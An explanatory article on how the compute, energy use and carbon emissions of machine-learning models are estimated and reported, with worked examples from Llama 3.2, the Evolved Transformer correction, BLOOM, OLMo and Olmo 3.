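# Compute and energy cost in choosing machine-learning models, and how that cost is reported

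## How a model's compute and energy are counted

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means repeatedly running it on example data, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Both require computation, which takes specialised chips, electricity and money. These requirements limit how large a model a developer can build and how long the developer can train it. They also often determine which finished model a customer uses.

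Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that researchers usually cannot retrieve power readings months or years after a training run. Most published figures for a model's compute and energy use are therefore calculated rather than metered. The full calculation converts the number of arithmetic operations in a job into chip-hours, chip-hours into the electricity drawn by the chips and the building around them, and electricity into the greenhouse gases emitted to generate it. An analyst can start from any of these quantities for which there is data, but every conversion needs a factor, and somebody often has to guess it.

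Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), so a chip that reaches one TFLOP/s performs a trillion (10^12) operations each second. Authors use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely for both quantities. Some authors also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total; *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, counts it as two. The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are built to do many such operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google has its own type, the TPU.

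### Two ways to count training compute

Both standard methods appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to interpret the EU's AI Act. One starts from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the job achieves. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips are idle some of the time while data arrives from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%.

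A chip's peak speed is easy to look up, but using the wrong figure can double a compute estimate. NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for its widely used H100 chip in a common 16-bit number format. That speed applies only with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because the model's parameters contain zeros in a set pattern. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes that the values are half as large without sparsity, so the figure for ordinary training is about 989 TFLOP/s.

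The other method starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6·P·D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step. The rule applies to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The Commission traces the rule to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

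The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, nearly every parameter of a transformer multiplies one input value, and the model adds the product to a running sum. Inference requires only this pass, so reading or producing one token takes about 2·P operations. Training adds the backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each number in the network. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open language model for code, explains why this takes twice as much computation. The computer must calculate gradients (rates of change) for the parameters and also for the inputs to each layer, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference will therefore have used as much computation as training once the model has processed three times as many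 tokens as it was trained on.

The rule underestimates the computation for long texts because it leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer draws on the tokens before it. Attention work involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. In the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of attention work to parameter work is the context length (the number of tokens the model handles at once) divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). For a width of 4,096 and a context of 1,024 tokens, attention adds about 2%, which is small enough to ignore. At the same width, attention and parameter work are equal at about 49,000 tokens, and at 131,000 attention takes more than two and a half times as much computation as the parameters do. The Commission's version of this caveat mistakenly compares the context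 length with the total number of parameters instead of the width. By that test, a model with a billion parameters could handle a context of several billion tokens before the rule needed correcting.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. These models contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. Using the total for P would make the estimate ten times too high.

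Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when possible, because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilisation rate. Neither formula defines which work to include in the total. EU rules, for instance, also count the computation used to generate some kinds of synthetic training data.

### One training run, from hours to carbon

The Commission works through the case of an unnamed language model with about a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The hours are chip-hours, so a thousand chips running for 370 hours would give the same total. The size, chip and hours all match Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the public data sheet, or model card, of a small open model that the company released in September 2024. With the Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

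370,000 × 3,600 s × 989·10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6·10^23 FLOP.

The card also gives the figures needed to check this estimate by the other method. With 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, 6·P·D is about 6.6·10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the hardware estimate. The two would agree if utilisation had been about 5%, or if many of the 370,000 hours went on work that the token count leaves out. Some did, because the token count covers only the main training phase and Meta refined the model afterwards. Meta also trained the model to imitate the outputs of two larger models, but the card lists the chip time for producing those outputs separately. The card doesn't give utilisation, so the gap remains unexplained. The smaller figure is probably closer to the number of operations in the main training phase, and the 50% utilisation assumed in the hardware estimate was probably too high.

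The disagreement matters less for energy, because chips draw power for as long as they run, even when they are well below their peak speed. An H100 has a maximum rating of 700 watts, and at that power 370,000 chip-hours use 259 megawatt-hours (MWh). Published estimates often use this shortcut of multiplying chip-hours by rated power.

An estimate based on the chips' rated power leaves out the rest of the server, including the ordinary processors that coordinate the work, the memory, the network connections and the fans. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server's power draw peaked at about 8.4 kW, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. That peak is 1.5 times the combined rating of the eight chips, which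 is 5.6 kW at 700 watts each. Multiplying the chip-only estimate by 1.5 puts the run's energy use at about 389 MWh.

The energy total also includes the data centre's overhead. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total electricity use of a data centre divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, every kilowatt-hour of computing adds another 0.1 kWh for cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution. The example assumes 1.1, which brings the total to about 427 MWh. That is realistic for a large modern operator. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average of 1.09 across the company's large data centres. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a higher industry average from its survey, at 1.52, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. At 1.52, the same run would use about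 590 MWh.

The last factor is carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Using 427 MWh causes about 21 tonnes of emissions on a very clean grid, at 50 grams of CO2 per kWh, and about 214 tonnes at 500 grams. Both intensities are realistic. According to the International Energy Agency, the world average was 435 grams in 2025, and the 2024 averages were 175 for the European Union and 565 for China.

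| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 370,000 | The developer's own record |
| Peak speed | 989 TFLOP/s | Manufacturer's specification |
| Utilisation | 50% | Assumption |
| Power per chip | 700 W | Manufacturer's maximum rating |
| Server factor | 1.5 | Peak reading on a different server |
| PUE | 1.1 | Assumption |
| Carbon intensity | 50 or 500 g/kWh | Assumption |

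Only the hours are specific to this run. The other inputs come from specifications, other machines or guesses, and the guesses can make the energy figure too high or too low. Epoch AI divides the server's rated 10.2 kW by the rating of its chips to get a server factor of 1.82, which would put the servers at about 472 MWh instead of 389. Measurements suggest a lower figure. Newkirk and colleagues combined the readings from that server with published benchmark data from others of the same type. The highest average over a whole training job was 7.79 kW, 76% of the rating, and estimates based on rated power were off by 27–37%. One job with poorly occupied chips averaged 4.6 kW. If Meta's servers drew the same power, they used about 213 MWh, less than the shortcut gives for the chips alone. Readings from Meta's servers would settle the question, although power sensors also have errors.

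Companies report carbon emissions in two ways. Location-based emissions reflect the grid that supplied the electricity, while market-based emissions credit the company for the renewable energy it buys. Meta gives this model's location-based emissions as 107 tonnes and its market-based emissions as zero. The difference between one developer's market-based figure and another's location-based figure therefore mostly reflects energy-purchasing contracts rather than the models.

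### Why the measures rank models differently

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), a study done at Google, found that a model's operations, hours, energy, money and carbon often do not rise and fall together. A developer can therefore make a model look efficient, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing to report a measure on which it does well.

Parameter count was the most misleading measure. It measures how much memory a model's numbers fill, and a design can separate that from the amount of computation done with them. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at successive layers, so it has few parameters but computes a great deal. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters but use only some of them for each input. Among image models, the one with more parameters can even need far less compute. A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square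 patches and treats each patch as a token, so smaller patches mean more tokens. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the version that Dehghani and colleagues tested had 86.5 million parameters, needed 78.5 billion FLOP per image and took 7.17 milliseconds. With patches of 64 by 64, it had 95.3 million parameters but needed under a billion FLOP and took 0.11 milliseconds.

Counting operations avoids that mistake but can still mislead about speed. The same researchers built one Vision Transformer with 48 narrow layers and one with 12 wide layers, both needing about 4.4 billion FLOP per image. On the same Google chips, the deep model took 0.64 milliseconds per image and the wide one 0.35, because each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish, whereas the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel. The deep model was also more accurate, at 61.8% against 58.3%. A developer who compared only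 FLOP and accuracy would therefore choose the deep model, but one who has to answer users quickly would need to weigh its accuracy against its slower speed. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of the gap between research measures and the speed of deployed language models, also treats FLOP as an often poor predictor of real efficiency.

Running time is closer to what users experience than the number of operations, but it depends on the software and hardware as well as the model. For example, replacing a large table of parameters with several smaller ones can cut operations by 75% and still make a model slower on a GPU, because GPU software handles one large multiplication better than many small ones. Some designs also run at markedly different speeds on GPUs and TPUs, so which of two models is faster can depend on the chip.

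Energy is power multiplied by time, so a training run that draws more power can use less energy if it finishes sooner. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with batches of 512 images in one run and 4,096 in the other. With the larger batches, the server drew more power, averaging 5.76 kW instead of 4.6 kW, but it finished in about five hours instead of 27 and used a quarter of the energy.

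Cloud companies usually bill for training by the chip-hour, so its cost depends on the going rate for a chip. The type of chip also matters a great deal. NVIDIA cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which one open model cost about $0.09 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage, because the two tests used different software and the B200 served each user a little more slowly. Still, a gap of more than four times is large enough that a heavier model on new chips could cost less than a lighter one on old chips.

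A model's carbon emissions depend on where it runs as well as how much energy it uses. Suppose the deep and wide image models draw equal power, but the slower, deep one runs on a grid that emits 50 grams of CO2 per kWh and the wide one on a grid that emits 500. The deep model uses more energy per image but causes less than a fifth of the emissions, because its electricity is cleaner. Carbon is therefore a poor measure of which model is better designed, though it is useful for deciding where to run one.

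Dehghani and colleagues recommend that authors report every available measure and limit their claims to the set-up they tested. They accept that the measures mostly agree within one family of models, such as small, medium and large versions of one design, so one measure may be enough there. The measures can disagree when the designs differ, and most people choosing a model have to compare different designs.

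### Measurement boundary and functional unit

Two energy figures in the same unit may describe different things, depending on the measurement boundary, which is the list of what a figure counts. The training run above used 259 MWh with a boundary around the chips, 389 MWh around the servers and 427 MWh around the building, so a report that gives one of these numbers without its boundary can lead readers to make false comparisons. The fans inside a server do the same job as the fans in the ceiling, but Newkirk and colleagues point out that in practice they are counted as computing equipment, which makes the building's PUE look slightly better than it is. A wider boundary would include embodied emissions, those from manufacturing the hardware. Newkirk and colleagues cite one assessment of Google's TPUs in which operation caused 90% of lifetime emissions, or 70% after credit for purchases of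 carbon-free power, so manufacturing accounts for a larger share as the electricity gets cleaner.

The functional unit is the piece of work for which compute or energy is counted, such as a token, an answer or a completed task. Suppose model A uses 1 watt-hour per answer and gets half its answers right, while model B uses 1.5 watt-hours per answer and gets 90% right. A uses a third less energy than B per answer, but more per correct answer (2 watt-hours, compared with about 1.7 for B).

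## The 2019 estimate for the Evolved Transformer and its correction

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) converted chip-hours to carbon to estimate the emissions from training the language models of the time. Their largest estimate was 284 tonnes of greenhouse gas for a research project at Google, which the press reported as the emissions from training one AI model. In 2021, researchers at Google recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes. Both groups published their calculations, so readers can trace the 88-fold difference.

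### How the 2019 estimate worked

The three researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran each model for up to a day and repeatedly sampled the power draw of the graphics chip, the main processor and the memory. They didn't need to finish the training, because they took the full training times and chip counts from the developers' own papers. For t hours of training on g graphics chips, the energy in kilowatt-hours is

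1.58 · t · (p_c + p_r + g·p_g) / 1000

where p_c, p_r and p_g are the average draws, in watts, of the processors, the memory and one graphics chip. The 1.58 is the average PUE of data centres worldwide in 2018. To get emissions, they multiplied by the US average carbon intensity of 0.954 pounds (0.433 kg) per kWh. The larger of the two original Transformer models, for example, trained for 84 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 chips. At an estimated 1,515 watts, that makes 201 kWh and 192 pounds of emissions.

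The 284-tonne estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains many variants of a design and keeps the best. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) used one to improve on the Transformer, testing the variants on English-to-German translation. The search trained 15,000 candidates for a total of 979 million steps and dropped most of them early. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the large Transformer, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps. They correctly calculated that, at that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on eight P100s and use 656 MWh, which gives 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

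An average car, including its fuel, emits about 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, so the estimated emissions from the search equalled those of about five cars. The researchers put this comparison in a summary table that lists the search under "Training one model (GPU)", although a developer runs such a search once and can then train the resulting design many times. News articles such as TechRadar's *Training a single AI algorithm emits as much CO2* and JPT's *Training a Single Artificial-Intelligence Model Can Emit as Much Carbon*, a repost from MIT Technology Review, also presented the comparison as being about training one model. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, found the claim in 9% of a sample of news articles about ChatGPT's energy use.

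Strubell and colleagues had firmer evidence for another large figure, the emissions from developing a language model of their own. They had logs of 4,789 training jobs, which ran over 172 days and used about 240,000 GPU-hours. Training the model once took 120 hours and caused 39 pounds of emissions, while the whole project caused 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much.

### Google's correction

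Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues had access to Google's internal data when they wrote *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them worked at Google, and they included all three researchers who had carried out the search, so the correction came from the company that had done the original work.

They explained that the search had trained small proxy models instead of full-size candidates to save time and money. Each candidate was about the size of the smaller Transformer, and each training step processed 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768. The researchers scaled up only the designs the search found. The proxy accounts for most of the overestimate, and Google's chips and data centre account for the rest.

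| Factor | 2019 estimate | Google's account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (P100 hours per 100,000 steps) | 28 | 12 | 2.33 |
| Batch size (chips per candidate) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Chip energy for the proxy search | 22.2 MWh (P100) | 6.8 MWh (TPU v2) | 3.27 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.433 | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Total emissions | 284 t | 3.2 t | 88 |

Correcting the model size and batch size, while keeping the P100s and the average data centre, reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Correcting the chips, the PUE and the grid reduces it by a further factor of 4.7, for a combined factor of 88. Almost all of the 4.7 comes from the chips and the PUE, because the electricity at the Georgia site was no cleaner than the US average.

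The operation counts support this. The search took 2.9·10^21 FLOP by Google's measurements. The 2019 assumptions imply about 5.3·10^22 FLOP, 18 times as many, at the P100 speed that Patterson and colleagues measured. Both papers contain small slips that don't change the result. For example, the 2019 paper gives 32,623 TPU-hours instead of 32,633, and Patterson and colleagues give 117,780 P100-hours instead of 117,480.

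One error made the 2019 estimate too low rather than too high. Strubell and colleagues measured power on a different chip, the Titan X, and estimated 189 watts per P100, including a share of the power for processors and memory. Google measured 296 watts per P100 for the large Transformer, also counting fans, network equipment and power supplies. With that figure, the 2019 estimate would have been about 444 tonnes.

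The factor of 88 also combines a mistake with a change of scenario. Strubell and colleagues estimated the search as if it had run on P100s in an average data centre, and their estimate for that scenario was 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of 4.7 is the difference between such a data centre and Google's.

### What outsiders could have known

Published information was enough to avoid the larger part of the error. So and colleagues had described the smaller model, the smaller batch and the single chip per candidate, but in separate sections of their paper. Their abstract describes searching directly on a computationally expensive translation task, so readers had little reason to expect a smaller proxy model. Patterson and colleagues accept that the details were scattered and hard to put together.

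The 2019 paper also contained evidence of the error. Strubell and colleagues calculated the search's length a second time, from a published training speed on Google's TPU, and correctly got about 32,600 chip-hours. Their table also gives 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or 2.2 million chip-hours. Both can be true only if one TPU does the work of 67 P100s, but Google later measured a ratio of four to five on full-size models. Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions for the TPU version because they could find no public figure for the chip's power draw. Even at the chip's maximum rating of 280 watts, their own PUE and grid factors give 6.2 tonnes, only about twice Google's figure.

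Outsiders could not have known the measured power draw of 208 watts or which data centre ran the search, and they still depend on Google for both. But anyone can check the factor of 18.7 against published papers, so most of the correction does not require trusting the company.

Some of Google's later comparisons need more caution. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) put the emissions from training the discovered model once at 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes that some papers had attributed to it. The 2.4 kg is a net figure that credits Google for the carbon-free power it buys in Iowa. Without that credit, the figure is 14.3 kg and the ratio is about 20,000. They also calculated that the search emitted 1,347 times as much as one training run, but this compares a search in Georgia with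 the net figure for training in Iowa. The search used 7.5 MWh of energy and the training run used 30 kWh, a ratio of about 250.

### What each side concluded

Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time and how much a model's results depend on tuning its settings. They also recommended publicly funded computing centres for universities, because they were concerned about who could afford this research. Patterson and colleagues concluded that authors should calculate and publish energy use and emissions themselves, because outsiders can easily get them wrong afterwards. Outsiders who estimate these figures for today's closed models face the same difficulty.

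Google's researchers also argued that a search can save more emissions than it produces. They estimated that using the Evolved Transformer to train Meena, a chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search emitted. If it had saved 25% of the energy, as they reported for translation, the saving would have been about 32 tonnes, or ten times the search's emissions.

*Primer* (2021), the paper on a later Google search, includes an emissions calculation of the kind that Patterson's group recommended. It gives the emissions from two large training runs as 2 × 343 W × 71,800 hours × 1.08 × 0.055 tonnes per MWh = 29.26 tonnes. Those inputs multiply to 2.93 tonnes, so either the total or one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten. Readers can detect the error because *Primer* lists the inputs.

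Strubell also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission* with Luccioni and others. The paper attributes the spread of the five-car claim to missing data and lost context. It stresses that the figure never described ordinary training, but it repeats the 284 tonnes without mentioning Google's correction.

### Green AI and the case for reporting efficiency

A month after the 2019 estimate, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed that researchers judge new work on efficiency as well as accuracy. They used "Red AI" for research that gets better results through massive computation, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without using more computation. They accepted that Red AI was valuable but thought it too dominant. They were concerned about its emissions, and that students and researchers without large budgets could no longer take part. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic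 review, lists many later definitions of the term and treats the 2019 definition as standard.

"Green AI" shows how little attention efficiency received by sampling 60 papers from three leading conferences and noting what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target of 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (general machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to support the paper's point.

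They summarised the cost of a research result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of experiments. The formula also helps to locate the mistake about the Evolved Transformer. The 2019 estimate used the right number of candidates and training steps, but it made each example 2.3 times too expensive and gave each candidate eight times too many examples.

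The standard measure Schwartz and colleagues recommended was the total FLOP needed to produce a result, including all the tuning experiments. They preferred it to carbon, electricity and running time, which vary with the grid or the hardware, and to parameter counts, which are a poor guide to the amount of work. They acknowledged that this measure doesn't account for memory use and that two implementations of the same model can need different amounts of computation.

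Patterson and colleagues objected that operation counts predict energy use poorly. Fetching a value from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation, and machine learning accounted for 70–80% of the operations at Google but only 10–15% of the energy. The objection is sound, and image-model tests by Dehghani and colleagues suggest that operation counts predict speed poorly too. Still, an operation count would have prevented the 2019 mistake, which was about the amount of computation. A published total of 2.9·10^21 FLOP would have ruled out a full-size search.

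### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In their 2022 article, Patterson and colleagues predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips built for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres, and sites with clean electricity. They calculated that together these practices had cut the emissions from training a model as good as the 2017 Transformer by a factor of 747 in four years. GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with about a fourteenth of the training emissions.

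They also reported that machine learning accounted for 10–15% of Google's energy use in a sampled week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google's total use rose from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a constant share would mean 26% more energy for machine learning.

Some early evidence fitted the forecast. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, shows no consistent rise in emissions within individual tasks, and emissions from translation models peaked in 2019. The large language models released since then are evidence against the forecast. Luccioni and colleagues list emissions of 552 tonnes for GPT-3, from 2020, and 8,930 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, 16 times as much. Although Meta's Llama 4 Scout uses a mixture-of-experts design, one of the recommended practices, it still caused 1,354 tonnes of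 emissions.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also finds that training impacts have grown despite efforts to reduce carbon. Better chips may not reverse this, partly because replacing hardware often saves electricity but adds manufacturing emissions. Patterson and colleagues had noted in 2021 that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use.

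*Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.2% of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face disclose any footprint, so nobody can add up the field's total. The forecast could also still come true by 2030, and it depended on the whole field adopting the practices. But Google, which had adopted them, reported emissions of 1,248 tonnes for a family of its open Gemma models, about 30 times those of GLaM. Although this compares several models with one, it suggests that the practices alone are not enough. They reduce the emissions needed to reach a given quality, but developers have kept training models that need far more computation.

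## BLOOM, OLMo and the full cost of developing a model

Developers who publish a model's energy use or emissions usually cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. They first train many smaller or abandoned versions to settle the design, choose the data and find errors. A few groups have published accounts of whole projects, in which the final runs took from less than 4% to 59% of the computing time.

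### BLOOM, the first detailed account

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers built it between May 2021 and May 2022 in an open project called BigScience, and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) used life cycle assessment, which counts a product's environmental impacts from manufacture through use to disposal. They had enough data to assess the stages from making the hardware to using the finished model.

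BLOOM's final training run lasted 118 days on about 384 NVIDIA A100 chips, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. The researchers couldn't record power throughout, so they multiplied the hours by the chip's rated 400 watts, which gives 433 MWh. The French grid emitted 57 grams of CO2 per kWh, so generating this electricity emitted 24.7 tonnes.

The researchers also measured how much power the cluster drew when it wasn't training a model. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. The researchers attributed the 91 kW of background power to the model throughout the training run, which added 257 MWh and 14.6 tonnes of CO2e. Applying the site's PUE of 1.2 to the chips' electricity would have added only about 5 tonnes, because PUE counts the power used by idle servers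 as computing power, not overhead.

However, the two electricity figures overlap, because the chips' rated power and the 64 kW both include the power the chips draw when idle. If the cluster drew the measured 200 kW for all 118 days, it used about 568 MWh and caused 32 tonnes of emissions, both 18% less than the published totals of 690 MWh and 39 tonnes.

For embodied emissions, the researchers had to use data for similar hardware. They assumed 2,500 kg for each server, based on the manufacturer's figure for a comparable machine, and 150 kg for each graphics chip, a minimum estimated by an outside source. Spread over six years at 85% use, the run's share was 11.2 tonnes. The run's total emissions were 50.5 tonnes, twice the figure for the chips' electricity alone.

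The clean grid affects this result more than any of these additions. BLOOM used 433 MWh of electricity and OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, used 324 MWh, but BLOOM caused 25 tonnes of emissions compared with OPT's 70. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first Llama models, recalculates the emissions of several models at the US average carbon intensity to compare them on equal terms. This raises BLOOM's emissions to about 180 tonnes. Outsiders who don't know where a model was trained can easily make an error of similar size. The method in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM because it assumes a different site and electricity mix.

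The whole BigScience project used 3.46 million GPU-hours and, at the GPUs' rated power, 1,163 MWh of electricity. The final run used 37% of this, an intermediate model with 104 billion parameters used 23%, and most of the rest went to smaller models, some of which BigScience also released. Luccioni and colleagues put the project's total emissions at 123.8 tonnes, including idle power and hardware manufacturing, but their components add up to 139.6 tonnes. They apparently added the whole project's idle and embodied emissions (73.3 tonnes) to the 50.5 tonnes for the final run instead of to the 66.3 tonnes from the whole project's chip electricity.

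### The Allen Institute's account of OLMo

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the parameters, data and code of its OLMo language models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) estimated the impact of a series of these models with between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. They logged the power used by the chips in one server more than once a second throughout each run, then scaled the readings up to include the other servers' chips. They did not count the power used by other server components, so their energy totals are lower bounds.

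| | Emissions (tonnes) | Water (thousand litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments before the final runs | 159 | 843 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 5 |
| Total | 493 | 2,769 |

The 813 experimental runs caused about a third of the total emissions and took 41% of the GPU-hours. The 312 tonnes for the final runs count one model's emissions as zero because the Institute trained it on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power. Using the same 149 MWh at the Institute's site in Texas would have caused about 49 tonnes of emissions.

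Nearly all the water evaporated at power stations. The Texas data centre cools its machines with a closed loop that consumes no water, but generating each kilowatt-hour of its electricity consumes about 1.3 litres. At the Institute's other site, in Iowa, the figure is 3.1 litres. Training the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in Iowa therefore used more than four times as much water as training the 7-billion-parameter one in Texas, but only about one and a half times as much electricity.

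Manufacturing accounts for 4% of the OLMo emissions, compared with 22% for BLOOM's final run. The share is smaller because Texas electricity emits almost six times as much carbon per kWh as BLOOM's supply did, which raises the total. Manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour are actually slightly higher for OLMo, since Morrison's group reused the BLOOM estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight chips and assumed a four-year life. The estimate is weak for both projects because neither group had manufacturing data for the chips it used.

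The power readings also show that demand varies widely during a training run. While the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was training, each chip drew more than 600 watts, over 85% of its maximum, but just over 100 watts whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. One run can cause thousands of these swings. They don't matter on a single server, but Morrison and colleagues warn that in a large data centre they make it harder for the grid to balance supply and demand.

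### Olmo 3 and the cost of experiments

In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU use, energy and water that went into Olmo 3, the Institute's next family of open models. In *Position*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that life cycle assessment should become the normal way to evaluate the resources machine-learning models use, and illustrate the approach with the earlier OLMo data.

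Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that writes out long reasoning first. Developing all four models took 8.34 million GPU-hours. The final runs used 1.49 million of those hours, and the other 82% went to experiments, including failed runs and searches for good settings.

| Stage | GPU-hours (thousands) | Share spent on experiments |
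|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4,074 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 8,335 | 82.2% |

The final pretraining runs are large enough to make up almost a third of the pretraining total. Later stages have short final runs, but each needs its own experiments to work out data and settings, so adding stages raises the share of the overall total that goes to experiments.

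The Institute also used 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate synthetic training data, meaning text written by models. With that included, the project used about 12.3 GWh of electricity and 15.9 million litres of water, and caused 4,251 tonnes of emissions. The researchers started from measured chip power and multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The estimate for synthetic data is rougher because they counted the two halves of each chip as separate GPUs, assumed that each half drew 200 watts, and applied the Texas site's carbon intensity to Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

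The researchers compare the 4,251 tonnes with the 493 tonnes of the earlier OLMo account and describe the increase as roughly eightfold. Without the factor of 1.74, which the earlier account didn't use, the increase is about fivefold. They also contrast the 82% for experiments with "about 50%" in the earlier work, but the earlier figure was the ratio of experiments to final runs. The comparable share of GPU-hours was 41%, so the share has doubled.

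Reasoning models use much more energy in the last stages of training. After the stages that both versions share, the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as the Instruct model's 5.7 MWh. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to problems with checkable solutions and learns from the correct ones. The Think model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the 98 MWh. The chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time until those answers were ready. But the shared stages took 1,515 MWh, so the final runs for the complete Think model used only 6% more energy than those for the Instruct model.

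Commercial developers seem to divide their computing budgets in a similar way. Epoch AI estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs accounted for 10–23% of research and development compute spending at three large AI companies. Morrison and colleagues cite this estimate in support of their own figure. As Epoch AI points out, experiments make up a smaller share of floating-point operations than of spending, because a chip that sits idle during an experiment costs money without performing operations. Morrison and colleagues mistakenly say that counting operations would make the gap larger because experiments use chips less efficiently.

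### Why the share varies between projects

Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, gave outside researchers the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a model with 7 billion parameters that listens and speaks in real time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that the final runs took less than 4% of the compute. Design work and the search for good settings took 71%. Another 11%, about three times as much as the final runs, went to safety analyses and ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. Kyutai did most of this work after finishing the model, partly for the scientific paper.

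Failed runs made up 42% of the total but used only 10% of the compute, because the team stopped most of them early. A few long runs, 13% of the total, used 89% of the compute. Developers can therefore cut the most waste by checking their largest runs carefully before and during training.

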